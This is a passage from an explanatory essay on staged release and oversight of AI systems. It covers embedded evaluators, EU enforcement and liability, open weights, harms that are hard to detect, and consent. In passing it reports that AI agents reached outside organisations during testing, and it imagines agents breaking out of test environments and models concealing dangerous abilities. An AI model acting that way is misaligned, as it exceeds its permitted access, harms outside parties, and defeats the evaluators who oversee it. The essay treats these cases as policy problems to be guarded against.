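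Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

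A more basic objection is that the companies can end these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, some of which it discloses itself. Gyges wrote this before METR's November reports, which weaken the suspicion that METR would approve whatever Anthropic did. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can observe and publish but can't stop a model's release. It therefore lacks the direct route to action that prof serious wanted the observatory to have.

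The EU's AI Office has some of that power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and impose fines to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). About three weeks later, the European Commission began asking companies about their safety practices. If embedded evaluators could give the AI Office their findings directly, including evidence they have to leave out of public reports, the result would be close to the proposed observatory.

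### Who pays when a trial goes wrong?

Monitoring doesn't compensate people harmed in a trial. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for injured people to get evidence from companies and to show that an AI system caused their injury. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised EU law on defective products does cover software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. But rules for products on the market are hard to apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

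According to Jahangir, the European Commission is looking into reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside organisations during testing. Uuk says that several members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, think the law does not fully protect people and businesses from such experiments. But Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

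A company can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, but the fine doesn't pay to repair a victim's computer systems. Liability would make the company pay for that damage, which would also give it a reason to keep the early stages of a release small, while the dangers are still unclear. Liability works only if victims can find out what harmed them, so the withdrawn directive's rules on evidence would have been especially useful for staged release.

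### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that anyone can download and run a copy. If a developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make people delete the old one. Waymo, by contrast, could correct the school-bus fault in every affected car.

Publishing a model also has a safety advantage. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the version it tested and avoid monthly updates that would make its record of safe use less relevant.

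The developer can get some of both benefits by first offering the model through its own servers and publishing the weights later. Before publication, it can watch for problems, withdraw access, and test altered versions that other people are likely to make. If a serious fault would be intolerable once copies were everywhere, the developer has to withhold the weights as a precaution, because no later stage can undo their publication.

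### Harms that are slow or thinly spread

Some harms are too small to detect at any one site. Suppose a triage model raises the death rate among emergency patients from 1% to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 160,000 patients triaged with the model and 160,000 without it. A hospital that sees 100 emergency patients a day would take more than four years to see enough patients for just one of those groups. Across 20 million visits, the same increase would mean 20,000 extra deaths.

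A small first stage would almost certainly miss this, and the hospital might take the lack of a visible problem as a reason to expand. Slow harms cause a similar mistake. If doctors lose their skills over several years, a three-month trial will end before they have lost much.

Planning before release can make such harms easier to detect. The hospital could test how well its doctors sort patients unaided before installing the model, then repeat the test every year. A health service could introduce the model at its hospitals in random order, pool the results, and compare hospitals that have the model with those still waiting. This comparison is possible only until every hospital has the model. These measures don't require anyone to know that a harm will occur, but someone has to choose which outcomes to record.

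### Harms too large to learn from

Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes. Stelling and colleagues point out that this approach can't work if the first accident is irreversible or global, as it might be if people lost control of an advanced AI system. In that case, even a small trial could cause the full harm. Models might also conceal dangerous abilities, so a record without accidents would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a cart.

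Near misses, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment without causing serious damage, can still serve as warnings. But nobody can count on getting such a warning before a catastrophe.

Here precautions have to be in place before the system can cause the harm, which may be well before public release. A developer can restrict what a new model can access, and decide in advance which test results would make it stop further training or internal use. A regulator can require the developer to show that each step is safe before taking it. No one yet knows what evidence should be enough, so a regulator who enforces this requirement strictly may have to stop some systems that would have been harmless.

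### People who never agreed to take part

A staged release is an experiment on the people it reaches. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing any new technology is a kind of social experiment, because some of its effects become known only through use. In a 2016 article he proposed conditions for such an experiment to be acceptable. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to learn about the effects, and the people running the experiment should contain its risks, expand it gradually and be willing to stop it.

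Medical researchers normally ask each participant for consent. The AI Act similarly requires informed consent, with limited exceptions, for some real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on sale. Participants can withdraw at any time. The hospital could likewise tell patients about the trial and let them choose to have a nurse sort them without the software.

Individual consent is impossible when the people at risk are pedestrians or unconscious patients. Van de Poel's conditions therefore also include approval by a democratically legitimate body, a say for those affected in how the experiment runs, and extra protection for vulnerable people. Early participants may bear most of the danger while later users get most of the benefit, so he asks for a fair distribution of both.

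The school district in Austin had no such say and could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away. Before the first car arrived, officials could have given the district the right to suspend the service while children were boarding buses, even without knowing what would go wrong.
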